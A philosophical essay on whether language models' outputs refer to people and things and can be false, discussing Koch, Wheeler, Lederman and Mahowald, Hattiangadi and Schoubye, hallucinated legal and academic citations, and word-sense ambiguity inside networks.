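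Koch replies that he was describing what engineers build models to do, and that a model can do it by a different mechanism from ours. He adds that a person who could not apologise or warn anybody could still refer to people by name. This seems right, because the argument requires only that the model's names keep the reference they had in the training text, and a model can differ from its human sources in many other ways without affecting that. Green himself suggests that "largely the same way" might be enough, though he thinks his own account makes the repair unnecessary.

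Green's other objection is more serious. For later uses of a name, Koch considers only an explicit intention or the mere absence of a conflicting one, but most intentions are implicit. Someone walking to the station intends to keep walking even if she isn't thinking about it. Green proposes that speakers need an implicit intention of this kind each time they use a name. If we asked someone who had mentioned Obama several times whether she meant a particular person, she would presumably say yes. If she said she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had referred to Obama, even though she had no conflicting intention.

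Koch could answer that her reply makes us suspect she was doing something else, such as testing a microphone. A sleeping person is a clearer case. If someone who knows who Obama is mumbles his name while asleep, it is natural to say that they mumbled Obama's name, even though they intended nothing. But the sleeper learned the name while awake, so the case supports Koch's account of later uses but leaves open whether a system with no intentions could learn the name.

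For learning, Koch has to rely on his claim about the intention's purpose. If the intention serves only to keep new uses of a name in line with old ones, anything that reliably does this should be enough. A photocopier does it without any intention, and the names on its copies still refer. Anyone who rejects Koch's conclusion therefore has to say what else the intention does when a person learns a name.

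### What the designers wanted

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that a model's output can be true or false and that the model's design helps to explain this. But Wheeler denies that models belong to the chains through which people pass on names. In his view, training uses internet posts only as data about which sequences of words are probable, not as sentences. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in his philosophy books, where what Kant and A. J. Ayer meant by their sentences is irrelevant to the count.

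The comparison understates what training preserves. If someone swapped two philosophers' names throughout the books, the count of "and" would stay much the same, but a model trained on the altered books would produce different sentences about both philosophers. Wheeler himself says the model as a whole ends up with an implicit semantics and a conception of the world.

Wheeler also relies on conversations with ChatGPT, which he takes to contradict Koch's description of how models work. The answers he prints describe software that splits text into pieces and learns probabilities, a description Koch doesn't dispute. Another answer in the same appendix states that a model's words "inherit their referential networks from human sources", which is very close to Koch's view. Wheeler defends ChatGPT's answers about itself by saying that they summarise public documentation. That may make them reliable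 about the training procedure, but the documentation doesn't settle what it takes to pass on a reference.

According to Wheeler, the reference in a model's output derives from its designers. He supposes that he and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account and receive automatic messages from their bank. Each message to "SAMUEL" is addressed to one of them in particular, although no employee has either man in mind. Wheeler thinks the name gets its reference from a standing intention shared by the bank and its customers. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can display a truth because its makers built it to do so. Wheeler borrows Millikan's term "proper function" for what something is supposed to do, and thinks a language model's proper function is to answer questions with true sentences.

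Wheeler doesn't think design is enough without human writing. If an accident produced an exact duplicate of a language model, as lightning produced Swampman, the duplicate's output would be neither true nor false. So on his view the model's connection to what people wrote also matters, although it differs from the connection one speaker has to another.

Stone and Stojnić argue that any account of this kind faces a difficulty because designers don't choose a chatbot's sentences. When ChatGPT produced the phrase "those pieces", apparently about Guinzburg's essays, no designer had decided that the output should refer to the essays or that it should use this phrase to do so.

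Wheeler can reply that a general intention is enough, since nobody at the bank was thinking of either Samuel. But the bank also has a record for each customer. One of the men filled in a form and the software copied his name from it, which connects the name in the message to him. The designers of a chatbot may want it to produce truths, but only the writing about Peano connects the string "Peano" to one Italian mathematician, so Wheeler still needs the history of the name.

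The designers' purpose also seems too easy to change to determine whether a network's words refer. Software that predicts text well can compress it, so an engineer might train the same network on the same text just to make files smaller, without caring whether its output is true. It would be odd if the network's "Peano" referred to nobody until a company decided to sell the network as a chatbot.

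Wheeler suggests another way a model's names might refer to their bearers. He thinks models treat names rather like descriptions, so Searle's cluster theory is roughly correct for them even though it is wrong for people. This would work for Peano in a model that had learned mostly accurate things about him. But if a model's only information about Peano came from Luke's article, the description would fit Gödel, and the model's false sentence about Peano would become a true one about Gödel. Appealing to the function of producing truths would make this worse. A thermostat that reads five degrees too high displays something false only because its display is about the actual temperature of the room, whether or not the reading is correct.

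### Doing without deference

Ostertag's conditional has another route to reference, which doesn't depend on design or on a model's mind. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference without Deference*, argue that externalists should never have required deference from anybody. They distinguish the view that ordinary speakers must defer to experts from Communal Deference, their name for the view, which they attribute to Kripke, that speakers must intend to use a term with the meaning it has in their language. They think both requirements are remnants of the theory externalism was supposed to replace. Externalists had argued that people can talk about the same thing without sharing any beliefs about it, but then required them to share an attitude.

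Cappelen and Deutsch use cases of ignorance and error, as Kripke did against descriptivism. Some people believe that religious gurus, not doctors, are the experts on arthritis. They defer to the wrong people, but their word "arthritis" still refers to arthritis. Other people misunderstand what deferring is, and this doesn't change what their words refer to either.

It is also hard to say which experts an English speaker should defer to. A leading specialist on arthritis might speak only Mandarin and never have heard the English word. A specialist who speaks English might misunderstand it. If we count only specialists who use the word correctly, we assume a correct use already exists, so their use can't be what makes it correct.

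Cappelen and Deutsch add that Putnam, whom many philosophers read as requiring deference to experts, never used the word "deference" in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'". The owner of a ring may rely on a jeweller to find out whether it is gold, but it doesn't follow that the jeweller helps determine what the owner's word "gold" refers to.

These cases are stronger objections to deference to experts than to Communal Deference. The guru's followers are wrong about who understands arthritis, but they presumably still intend to speak English like everyone else. A counterexample to Communal Deference would need speakers who use a word with its usual reference without intending to speak the language of their community. Very young children and people talking in their sleep are the most promising examples, but a defender can reply that the child has this intention implicitly and that the sleeper had it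 earlier.

The aardvark example, apparently the best evidence for Communal Deference, may not support it at all. Stone and Stojnić argue that the owner has coined a different name with the same spelling as the emperor's, rather than used the emperor's name with a new reference. They point out that "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't mean that the emperor lost the battle and the aardvark needs the bath, as it could if one name had both references. Cappelen and Deutsch's definition of Communal Deference also exempts people who are introducing a term. If the owner was introducing a name, the example shows that a new name can have a new bearer, not that people who use an old name must intend to preserve its reference.

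On this view, a model needs nothing to replace the intention. Its "Peano" has to be a use of Peano's name, not a new name or an accidental match, and the string's history may be enough to establish that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this kind of externalist reply in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*.

Cappelen and Josh Dever had earlier proposed a more general revision. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they argued that the words of AI systems can refer, but they thought that "crippling anthropocentric biases" kept existing externalist theories from explaining how. Kripke's account, for example, is about people who hear names from other people and form intentions. Cappelen and Dever wanted to remove these human details and keep the general idea that history connects a word to a thing. Mandelkern and Linzen disagree that this is needed, because they think the standard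 theories already give some support to the view that models' words can refer.

In a later book that Stone and Stojnić discuss, Cappelen and Dever also argue for the much stronger claim that chatbots are full linguistic agents, but their externalism doesn't depend on it. They list features of machine learning that could connect a system to things in the world, including its training data, its design and its loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce).

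If all of these can help determine what a word refers to, a model's words could refer to different things from ours, as Cappelen and Dever accept. For example, developers often train a model further on people's ratings of its answers, and these ratings partly reflect what pleases the raters. If such training affected reference as well as behaviour, a word in the output could refer to something and an English reader could still misunderstand it. Koch's argument avoids this result because it treats the model as continuing human usage, which remains the standard for what its words refer to.

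### When somebody changes the names

Koch says in a footnote that engineers could train an AI system to depart from human usage, although they don't train language models to do so. Imagining such departures is a good way to find out how far a design can substitute for the intention.

Suppose a company protects people's privacy by replacing each person's name throughout its training text with a single substitute, so that "Peano" always becomes "Rossi". A model trained on this text outputs "Rossi published axioms for arithmetic". This "Rossi" plausibly still refers to Peano, just as a pseudonym in a medical case study refers to the patient.

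Now suppose the software picks a new name at random for each occurrence. The string "Peano" then replaces the names of thousands of different people in football reports, court records and biographies. The model learns from this text by the same procedure and with the same goal as before. Its "Peano" has causal connections to all of those people, and there is no good reason to say it refers to any one of them. Koch can accept this, because he assumes that the names in the training text refer and claims only that training preserves their reference. But the example shows that the design can't make up for a missing history, since a model with the same design can produce names that refer or names that don't, depending on the text it learned from.

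Suppose instead that the software swaps "Peano" and "Gödel" throughout the text, and the model then outputs "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". These are Luke's words, but every "Peano" in the training text replaced somebody's use of "Gödel". By Koch's standard the name in the output should refer to Gödel, because the model has continued the use in its training text, even though that text no longer uses the name as English speakers do. Someone who knew about the swap could decode the sentence and learn something true from it, but an ordinary reader would take it to be about Peano and call it false.

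In these examples the change happens before training starts. A change halfway through is harder to interpret. Suppose a model first learns from ordinary text, in which "Peano" stands for Peano. The company then continues training with documents that credit Peano with everything Gödel did, until the model regularly outputs "Peano" where "Gödel" belongs. Either the model now produces errors about Peano, or it has acquired a new use of his name.

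A person's intentions would normally decide this. Luke picked up a false claim from an article, but he still means to use "Peano" as other people do, so he is wrong about Peano. If two spies agree to use "Peano" as a code name for Gödel, they aren't wrong about either man, even if they write the same sentences as Luke. The model's design doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because training makes it imitate the ordinary texts and the later documents alike.

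The company might have wanted to plant a falsehood about Peano or to set up a code. The same documents could serve either purpose and would produce the same model. If the company's purpose determines whom the name refers to, the designers' intentions matter, as Wheeler thinks, and Koch can't say that the design alone replaces the intention. If it doesn't, the question of whom the name refers to may have no answer.

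Evans offered a way to decide without appealing to intentions. On his theory, a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it, and Koch thinks his own conclusion about models can survive on this theory too. As more of what the model outputs about "Peano" comes from Gödel's life, the name gets closer to referring to Gödel. But this test may give the wrong answer for Luke. His only substantial information about "Peano" also comes from something Gödel did, and he still uses the name for Peano. The natural explanation is that Luke would accept a correction from people who know the name better, which is a form of deference.

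So the intention, or something like it, can distinguish a mistake about a name's bearer from a decision to use the name for someone else, a role that Koch's argument leaves out. This role matters for a model only if its training leaves open which of the two is happening. In discussions of arithmetic, ordinary training text uses "Peano" for the Italian mathematician far more often than for anyone else. The occasional article like Luke's makes a false claim about him without starting a new use of his name, and developers don't normally train a model to use the name for Gödel. The missing intention therefore makes little difference here, and there is good reason to think that "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano. The case is weaker for a person who appears in three documents alongside two others of the same name, because those documents may not contain one consistent use of the name for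 the model to continue.

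## How words combine into a new sentence that can be false

Even if "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano, the output isn't necessarily false. The names on a guest list refer to people, but the list makes no claim about them. Luke's message is false because its words form a sentence in which "proved that arithmetic is incomplete" describes the man "Peano" refers to. For a model's output to be false in the same way, something must also join its words into a sentence.

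Rhee argues that we should look at how a text was produced, not at whether a reader can attach a meaning to it. Lederman and Mahowald apply this approach to whole sentences. They begin with a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that language models are cultural technologies like libraries and printing presses. On this view, models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed the comparison, and the writer Ted Chiang similarly likened prompting a model to searching a library for passages close to the prompt. A bibliotechnist who thinks that model text has meaning must say that its meaning is derivative, like that of the text on a photocopy.

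The meaning of a photocopy is easy to explain, because even an accidental copy keeps the words in their original order. But language models routinely produce sentences that nobody has written before. If Luke's sentence appears nowhere in a model's training text, the model's version can't inherit its meaning from an original.

### Swapping the names in a sentence

Lederman and Mahowald answer this challenge with a very simple program. It finds the names in a sentence by looking them up in a database, and replaces each one with a name drawn at random from its source text. In an earlier draft, they imagine it turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". They judge the new sentence to be meaningful and false, even if nobody has ever thought of it before.

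In the new sentence, "Barack Obama" comes from writing about the former president, which gives the name its reference. The other words come from the sentence about Shakespeare, as does the structure, in which the name at the front identifies the person said to have been born in 1564. Lederman and Mahowald call what holds the words of a sentence together "glue". The program passes this glue on because it puts names only where there were names before.

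The same program could produce Luke's sentence. Given "Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and a source text that mentions Peano, it will sometimes return "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". This sentence is false for the same reason as Luke's, even though nobody has confused the two logicians.

A model that draws single words at random also copies words that refer, but it doesn't copy any glue. Lederman and Mahowald compare a sentence it forms by chance to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of writing. They say the same about the even less likely case where the model happens to draw all the words of a sentence, in order, from a single passage. The sentence then matches the passage as exactly as a photocopy would, but only by accident.

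Lederman and Mahowald call the missing ingredient causal sensitivity. Roughly, a process is causally sensitive to a feature of its source text if its output has that feature because the source text has it. They suggest a two-part test: the process would reliably produce output with the feature if the source text had it, and output without the feature if the source text lacked it. The name-swapping program passes the test for sentence structure, since it turns sentences into sentences and scrambled words into scrambled words. The model that draws single words fails the first part, because it turns good prose into gibberish. They say that passing is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal sensitivity, so the test only provides evidence of it.

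The test doesn't depend on what units the machine works with. A photocopier responds to ink, not words, but it reliably produces words when someone feeds it words. Likewise, it doesn't matter that a language model works with tokens, many of which are only parts of words. A model that picks single letters according to how common they are will produce nonsense. But Lederman and Mahowald think a model that chose each letter based on the previous nine might produce real words reliably enough for them to have meanings.

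### Why grammar is not enough

The name-swapping program preserves grammar, but Lederman and Mahowald deny that this is the feature that matters. They cite sentences such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail", an example from Gulordava and colleagues, who made such sentences by replacing words with others of the same grammatical category. The sentence is grammatical and each word means something, but Lederman and Mahowald count the whole as meaningless. A process could therefore preserve grammar perfectly and never produce a meaningful sentence.

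They propose intelligibility instead. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand an instance of it in line with the conventions of English. An intelligible string can be false, as "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is, and a particular reader may fail to understand it. The ants' trail is intelligible too, because people have understood other instances of the same string. But the trail is meaningless, since ants don't make intelligible shapes in response to intelligible writing.

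Some philosophers would say that the sentence about fighter hair is meaningful but absurd, and perhaps even false. If they are right, grammar may be enough to combine words into a meaningful sentence. Lederman and Mahowald can accept this, because they let readers substitute a different feature, such as semantic well-formedness, and say that nothing essential in their argument depends on the choice.

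Language models seem to pass the test for any of these features. Almost everything they produce is intelligible, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model's new sentences, including the false ones, have derivative meaning. Answering every question about Shakespeare's birth with nonsense would be some evidence that a model lacked the required sensitivity, but giving a wrong date would not.

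### A source text of two sentences

Suppose the source text consists of "Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and "Peano proved that addition is associative". It contains every word of Luke's sentence, but not the sentence itself.

The first model draws six words independently. The text has twelve words, counting repetitions, and "proved", "that" and "is" each occur twice. The chance of drawing "Peano" first is 1/12, the chance of drawing "proved" next is 2/12, and so on. The chance of drawing Luke's sentence is (1 × 2 × 2 × 1 × 2 × 1)/12⁶ = 8/2,985,984, or about 1 in 373,000.

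The second model picks each word based on the one before it. It starts with "Gödel" or "Peano" and always continues with "proved that". It then picks "arithmetic" or "addition", adds "is", and ends with "incomplete" or "associative". The two options are equally likely at each of these three choices. Luke's sentence requires one particular option each time, so its probability is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

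This model can produce eight sentences, all equally likely. Half are odd because they describe arithmetic as associative or addition as incomplete. This happens because the last word depends only on "is", not on the subject of the sentence. A model that uses the previous two words avoids this problem, since "arithmetic is" can only be followed by "incomplete". A model that uses the previous three words can't produce Luke's sentence, because "Peano proved that" can only be followed by "addition".

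| Earlier words the model takes into account | Chance of Luke's sentence | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 373,248 | Almost always gibberish |
| One | 1 in 8 | Eight grammatical sentences, four of them odd |
| Two | 1 in 4 | Four sensible sentences |
| Three | 0 | Copies of the two originals |

Lederman and Mahowald think the model that draws words independently has not produced a false sentence, even on the rare occasion when it outputs Luke's words. They are less sure about models that look back one or two words. Their example is "Shakespeare wrote plays", where the only connection between "Shakespeare" and "plays" goes through "wrote". The published version concludes that longer sentences from such models probably aren't meaningful, and the draft adds that this is "much more of a borderline case".

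The missing connection can't be the whole explanation, because the name-swapping program chooses "Barack Obama" without regard to "was born in 1564", and that sentence still counts as false. A better explanation is that the program would preserve the structure of almost any sentence, whereas the models that look back one or two words do so only because this source text is simple. Suppose we add a third sentence, "The theorem that Gödel proved is famous". The word "is" now follows one of the three occurrences of "proved", so the model that looks back one word will continue "proved" with "is" a third of the time and can output "Peano proved is incomplete". The model that looks back two words can output "Gödel proved is famous". The name-swapping program still preserves the structure of the new sentence.

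So a sentence's probability doesn't determine whether it says anything. If the name-swapping program had a million names to choose from, it would hardly ever produce Luke's sentence, but the sentence would be false whenever it did. The model that looks back one word produces the same sentence an eighth of the time, but it is doubtful that the sentence says anything when it does. The test for causal sensitivity suggests that whether the sentence says anything depends on how the process would handle other source texts.

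This doesn't give us a sharp line, because a process can be more or less reliable. Even a single language model can fall on either side, depending on its settings. One setting controls how randomly the software chooses each model token, and if an engineer turns it up far enough, a good model produces gibberish. If Luke's sentence turned up once in a million pages of this, it would be a fluke. At ordinary settings, language models are far from the borderline. So are some much cruder systems, such as Stone and Stojnić's imagined bot, which finds relevant passages and joins them with simple paraphrases. They call the process mindless but count its output as English with its ordinary meaning.

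### A name that nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald's account works for new sentences made of old words, but models can also make up names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, refer to that person by an invented name and give true facts that would let them guess who it was. The output described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, grew increasingly paranoid, played a part in the Committee of Public Safety, the body in charge of the Reign of Terror, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. The name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. But if GPT-4 really made it up, nobody in the training text had used it for him, so the model can't have copied its reference from there.

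They also describe a harder task, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it and uses those names to describe it. No earlier writing could be about this picture, because it didn't exist until the model drew it.

A bibliotechnist has to find another human source for the name's reference. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have argued that human feedback in the later stages of training is essential to meaning. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without this training also produce apparently meaningful text, and they expect such models could play the naming game well enough. They also think appealing to the designers' intentions doesn't help, because two teams could build the same model for different purposes.

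The user might supply the intention by wanting the new name to refer to whoever best fits the text. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that generates prompts at random and happens to produce theirs. They think "Marion Starlight" in the response would still refer to Robespierre, even though nobody meant anything by the prompt.

Meaning might instead depend on the reader. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever proposed that we assign a text the meanings that give its interpreter the most knowledge. This excludes marks made by the wind, which are too random to teach anyone anything. But suppose a species of frog evolved a croak that sounds like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain. Listeners could learn about the weather from the croak, but Lederman and Mahowald deny that it would mean what the English word means. They think the appeal to readers is the bibliotechnist's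 most promising reply, but that it needs more work.

On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to refer to something with it. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre and no human intention explains this, the obvious alternative is that GPT-4 had the intention. Whether it could have one depends on what intentions are.

### Beliefs as good explanations

Lederman and Mahowald turn to interpretationism, a theory they associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. If we suppose that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that they will buy some, that they won't want more after several cups, and that they may want it again tomorrow. Atomic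 physics could in principle predict this more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict when it will fall.

Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to describe Lu. It might answer that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. It is much easier to explain this answer by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has general beliefs about such people than by tracing it to the training text and the model's numerical settings. Attributing beliefs can work even when the model makes something up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if its answers to every question were wildly inconsistent, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

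Stone and Stojnić describe how users of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that applied simple patterns to what they typed, felt they were talking to a sympathetic person. Interpretationists can say those users were mistaken, because ELIZA's rules predict its replies, including its blunders, better than attributing beliefs to it would. On their view, having beliefs doesn't require consciousness or much intelligence. Lederman and Mahowald point out that many philosophical views allow that fish have beliefs, but few people fear that fish are superintelligent.

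If language models have intentions in this undemanding sense, "Marion Starlight" is no longer a problem, because GPT-4 intended the name to refer to Robespierre and the usual theory of how people introduce names applies. Lederman and Mahowald treat this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They also have some sympathy for bibliotechnists who deny that the invented name means anything.

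Stone and Stojnić make the argument stronger than this, as though Lederman and Mahowald had concluded that the name could refer to Robespierre only if GPT-4 intended it to. Stone and Stojnić's reply is still relevant because it is meant to show that the name's reference doesn't depend on anyone's intention. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and writes much the same text about Marion Starlight. The friend is thinking of Paul Barras, another Revolutionary politician, but has misremembered the facts. Stone and Stojnić say the text is still about Robespierre because he is the one it fits.

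This verdict is open to doubt. If the friend reveals that the answer was Barras, the other player will protest that nobody executed Barras. That player takes "Marion Starlight was executed" to be a false statement about Barras, which suggests that the friend's choice settled whom the name stood for. If Stone and Stojnić were right, all of the clues would have been true and the friend would only have announced the wrong answer. Their trivia contestant who says "rats" instead of "cats" is a better example of words overriding an intention, because "rats", unlike "Marion Starlight", already had a meaning.

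The clues also fit Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the Committee of Public Safety with Robespierre and died on the guillotine the same day. Robespierre may fit the whole text better, but the friend's version leaves out the Committee and the paranoia, so it distinguishes the two men less clearly. If the friend had been thinking of Saint-Just, it would be natural to say that the text was about Saint-Just.

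Bibliotechnists can also explain how "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre without relying on the model's intentions or a perfect fit. Suppose a program takes a biography of Robespierre and replaces his name with a random string of letters. The book is still about Robespierre, and the string plausibly refers to him, although the program intends nothing. "Marion Starlight" may refer to him in a similar way if the model drew its clues from writing about him and replaced his name with a new one. Replacing his name with "Barack Obama" would be different because that name already has a bearer.

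This explanation doesn't cover the new picture. But if a model draws one rooster and outputs "Ted is the rooster", the conventions of English may be enough to attach the name to that part of the drawing, as Stone and Stojnić think. Invented names are therefore weaker evidence of intentions than they seem. Interpretationists who think beliefs and intentions explain a model's other behaviour already have a reason to attribute those states to the model, and other people can explain the names without them.

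### Court cases that do not exist

"Marion Starlight" has a real person to refer to, but a made-up case citation may refer to nothing. In 2025 a California appeals court decided *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his briefs without checking the results. According to a law library blog at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in the opening brief were made up. The court fined the lawyer $10,000. In its opinion, quoted in the legal blog post *ai sanctions reach ca* (2025), the court also wrote that many of the cited cases don't discuss the relevant topics and that "a few of the cases do not exist at all".

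Most of these errors are like Luke's. If a brief attributes a quotation to a real case that doesn't contain it, the brief says something false about that case. Sentences about cases that don't exist are more puzzling, because there is no case for them to be wrong about. An example would be "*Harlow v. Pendry* requires landlords to give notice", if there were no such case.

Bertrand Russell and P. F. Strawson disagreed about sentences of this kind. In "On Denoting" (1905), Russell took "The present King of France is bald" to say that there is exactly one present King of France and that he is bald. France was already a republic, so on this reading the sentence is false. Strawson replied in "On Referring" (1950) that someone who uses such a sentence takes the king's existence for granted and doesn't assert it. On his view, the sentence has a meaning, but if there is no king, the question of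 whether the speaker has said something true or false doesn't arise.

Russell extended his analysis to ordinary names by treating them as abbreviated descriptions. Kripke's arguments make this hard to accept for "Peano", but a legal citation is much like a description. It gives the names of the parties and the location of the decision. We can therefore take the sentence in the brief to claim, among other things, that there is a decision between those parties at that location, and that claim is false. This also explains how the court could truthfully say that some of the cases don't exist. It meant that no decisions match the citations. Strawson has to treat statements about existence as an exception, because a statement that denies something exists can't presuppose that it does.

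If a judge asked whether *Harlow v. Pendry* requires notice, a plain "no" would be misleading because it would suggest that the case exists and went the other way. Strawson explains this better than Russell does, but Russell can answer that the denial is ambiguous. "*Harlow v. Pendry* doesn't require notice" is true if it means that no such case requires notice, and false if it means that the case exists and doesn't require notice.

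It also matters what the rest of the sentence is about. Strawson later accepted that it seems false to say that the King of France visited an exhibition, because we can check who visited it. Similarly, "The California Supreme Court decided *Harlow v. Pendry* in 1998" seems plainly false, since the court is real and anyone can look through its decisions for that year. For citations, Russell's answer is usually the more natural one. But even on Strawson's view, the sentence in the brief differs from the ants' trail because its words form a meaningful English sentence, which fails to be true or false only because the case doesn't exist.

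Many invented citations are partly based on real publications. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) took academic references that several models had generated and that had failed verification, and scored how closely each one resembled a publication in an index. About 58 per cent probably referred to real papers but narrowly missed the threshold for a match, and 31 per cent looked like corrupted versions of real titles. Another 5 per cent were "distant chimeras", loosely based on real work, and 6 per cent resembled nothing in the index. The proportions vary with the sample and the definitions. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that a study of 100 invented citations in papers from the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference classed 66 per cent as total fabrications.

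A citation with a few wrong details may not exactly fit any paper. On a strictly descriptive view it then refers to nothing, but if it derives from a real paper's title, it may refer to that paper and misdescribe it, as Luke misdescribes Peano. A high similarity score doesn't prove that it derives from a real title, because a made-up title can resemble one by coincidence. The name in a citation can also refer to someone even if the title refers to nothing. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes a citation that credits "Nanda, N." with a 2023 paper on how a language model works internally. No paper has the cited title, but the name may well refer to the researcher Neel Nanda, in which case the citation says something false about him.

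*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found references in which models had combined real-sounding surnames from a field into author lists that match no actual paper. Each surname might refer to a researcher, but the reference as a whole doesn't misdescribe any paper. Similarly, when a title mixes parts of several real titles, there is no good reason to say it refers to any of those papers unless one is clearly its main source.

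## What fixes which statement an ambiguous sentence makes

Many sentences can make more than one statement. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" leaves open whether Frank or the boy had the briefcase. After "Sita saw Maya from a distance", the sentence "She was wearing her red glasses" has four readings, because "she" and "her" can each stand for either woman. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age, and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general.

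If the object in the window is a cricket bat, one of the two statements about it is true and the other is false, so we can't call the sentence false until something settles which statement it makes. These examples come from *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, in which Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only the intentions of whoever produces a sentence can settle this. They also claim that language models can't have the right kind of intentions, and conclude that the models' output has no meaning.

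### What Sita said about the bat

Sita sees something in the window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, and on that reading what she said is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people will still judge it false. If so, Sita's intention determines what "bat" means here, even though the circumstances favour the other reading.

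Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow one kind of exception. Suppose Sita overhears somebody say that a bat is stuck in the window, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her report means whatever the first speaker meant, even though she doesn't know whether that was the animal or a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think such cases are rare among people, but these cases might be normal for a language model, since its words come from other people's writing. However, a model seldom repeats one person's sentence. It has learned "bat" from texts about both caves and cricket, and something still has to determine which use a particular "bat" continues.

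Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument that a model's ambiguous sentences are meaningless to every sentence it produces. A word is just a sound or a shape, and countless possible languages could give it different meanings. Conventions attach a meaning to it, but they vary from place to place. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. So in their view a speaker's intentions have to select the conventions that apply. The speaker still can't choose just any meaning. Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect Canadians to understand her.

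This extension is weaker than the argument about "bat". A shape has no meaning by itself, but it doesn't follow that only an intention can connect it to a language. The word's history might connect it, unless Kripke was right that taking over a word's reference requires an intention.

A sentence can also have meaning without making a single statement. If nothing is stuck in the window, "A bat is stuck in the window" is false on both readings, so we can call it false without choosing between them. Luke's sentence is also false on every reading, because more than one person has had the surname Peano, but none of them proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

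### Why a model is supposed to lack the intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require speakers to think about conventions whenever they speak, because the relevant beliefs and intentions can be implicit. Sita's implicit beliefs about "bat" consist in having two concepts that correspond to the word, one for the animal and one for the equipment. An implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. If a thought containing the animal concept leads Sita to say "A bat is stuck in the window", she intends to talk about an animal, even if she couldn't explain this.

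Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a model can't meet even this standard. The software that divides text into model tokens picks frequent chunks, which often aren't words or meaningful parts of words. Each chunk also gets the same number wherever it occurs. They infer that a model has a single vector, or list of numbers, for "bat", so a state that involves this vector couldn't determine which kind of bat the output is about. They make a similar complaint about "Muhammad", a name shared by millions of people. If one vector served for all of them and was learned mostly from text about the famous boxer, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

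Another reason is that training rewards only the prediction of tokens, even when the text is an answer to a question. If a model intends anything, they say, it intends to predict the next token. The same kind of network can learn from images, brain scans or protein sequences. It operates on numbers, and they see no way for it to tell whether those numbers encode English sentences or the brain activity of a fish.

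Finally, they compare how Sita and a model would answer someone who asks the way from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. Sita understands the two names, remembers which train to take and says what she believes. They say the model does none of this, and the software picks each chunk of its answer partly at random. Sita could word her answer in many ways that all give the same directions, but the model's random choices might lead to directions that contradict each other.

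### Four uses of "bank"

A word has a single vector only at the point where it enters the network. *ICA Lens* (2026) describes what happens to "bank" inside GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The researchers wrote a short story in which the word occurs four times, twice meaning a financial institution and twice meaning the edge of a river. They used a statistical method to split the network's state at each occurrence into components, which they labelled by checking what kinds of text activated them.

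All four occurrences of "bank" were identical at the input. A few layers later (a layer is one stage of the network's computation), "Maya stopped at the bank" activated a component labeled "Financial", although the story hadn't yet mentioned money. The "grassy bank" where Maya sits beside the water activated components for water, places and sitting.

Mandelkern and Linzen had already made this kind of reply about the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" could be the fruit or the bird. They think we can tell which it is without ascribing intentions to the model. We can examine the vector, check whether the model gives other birds a high probability in the same place, or read the surrounding text. On vectors, they cite a 2019 study by Andy Coenen and colleagues, who found that different senses of a word form separate clusters inside BERT, a Google model. But BERT uses the words on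 both sides of the one it is processing, whereas chatbots normally work from left to right.

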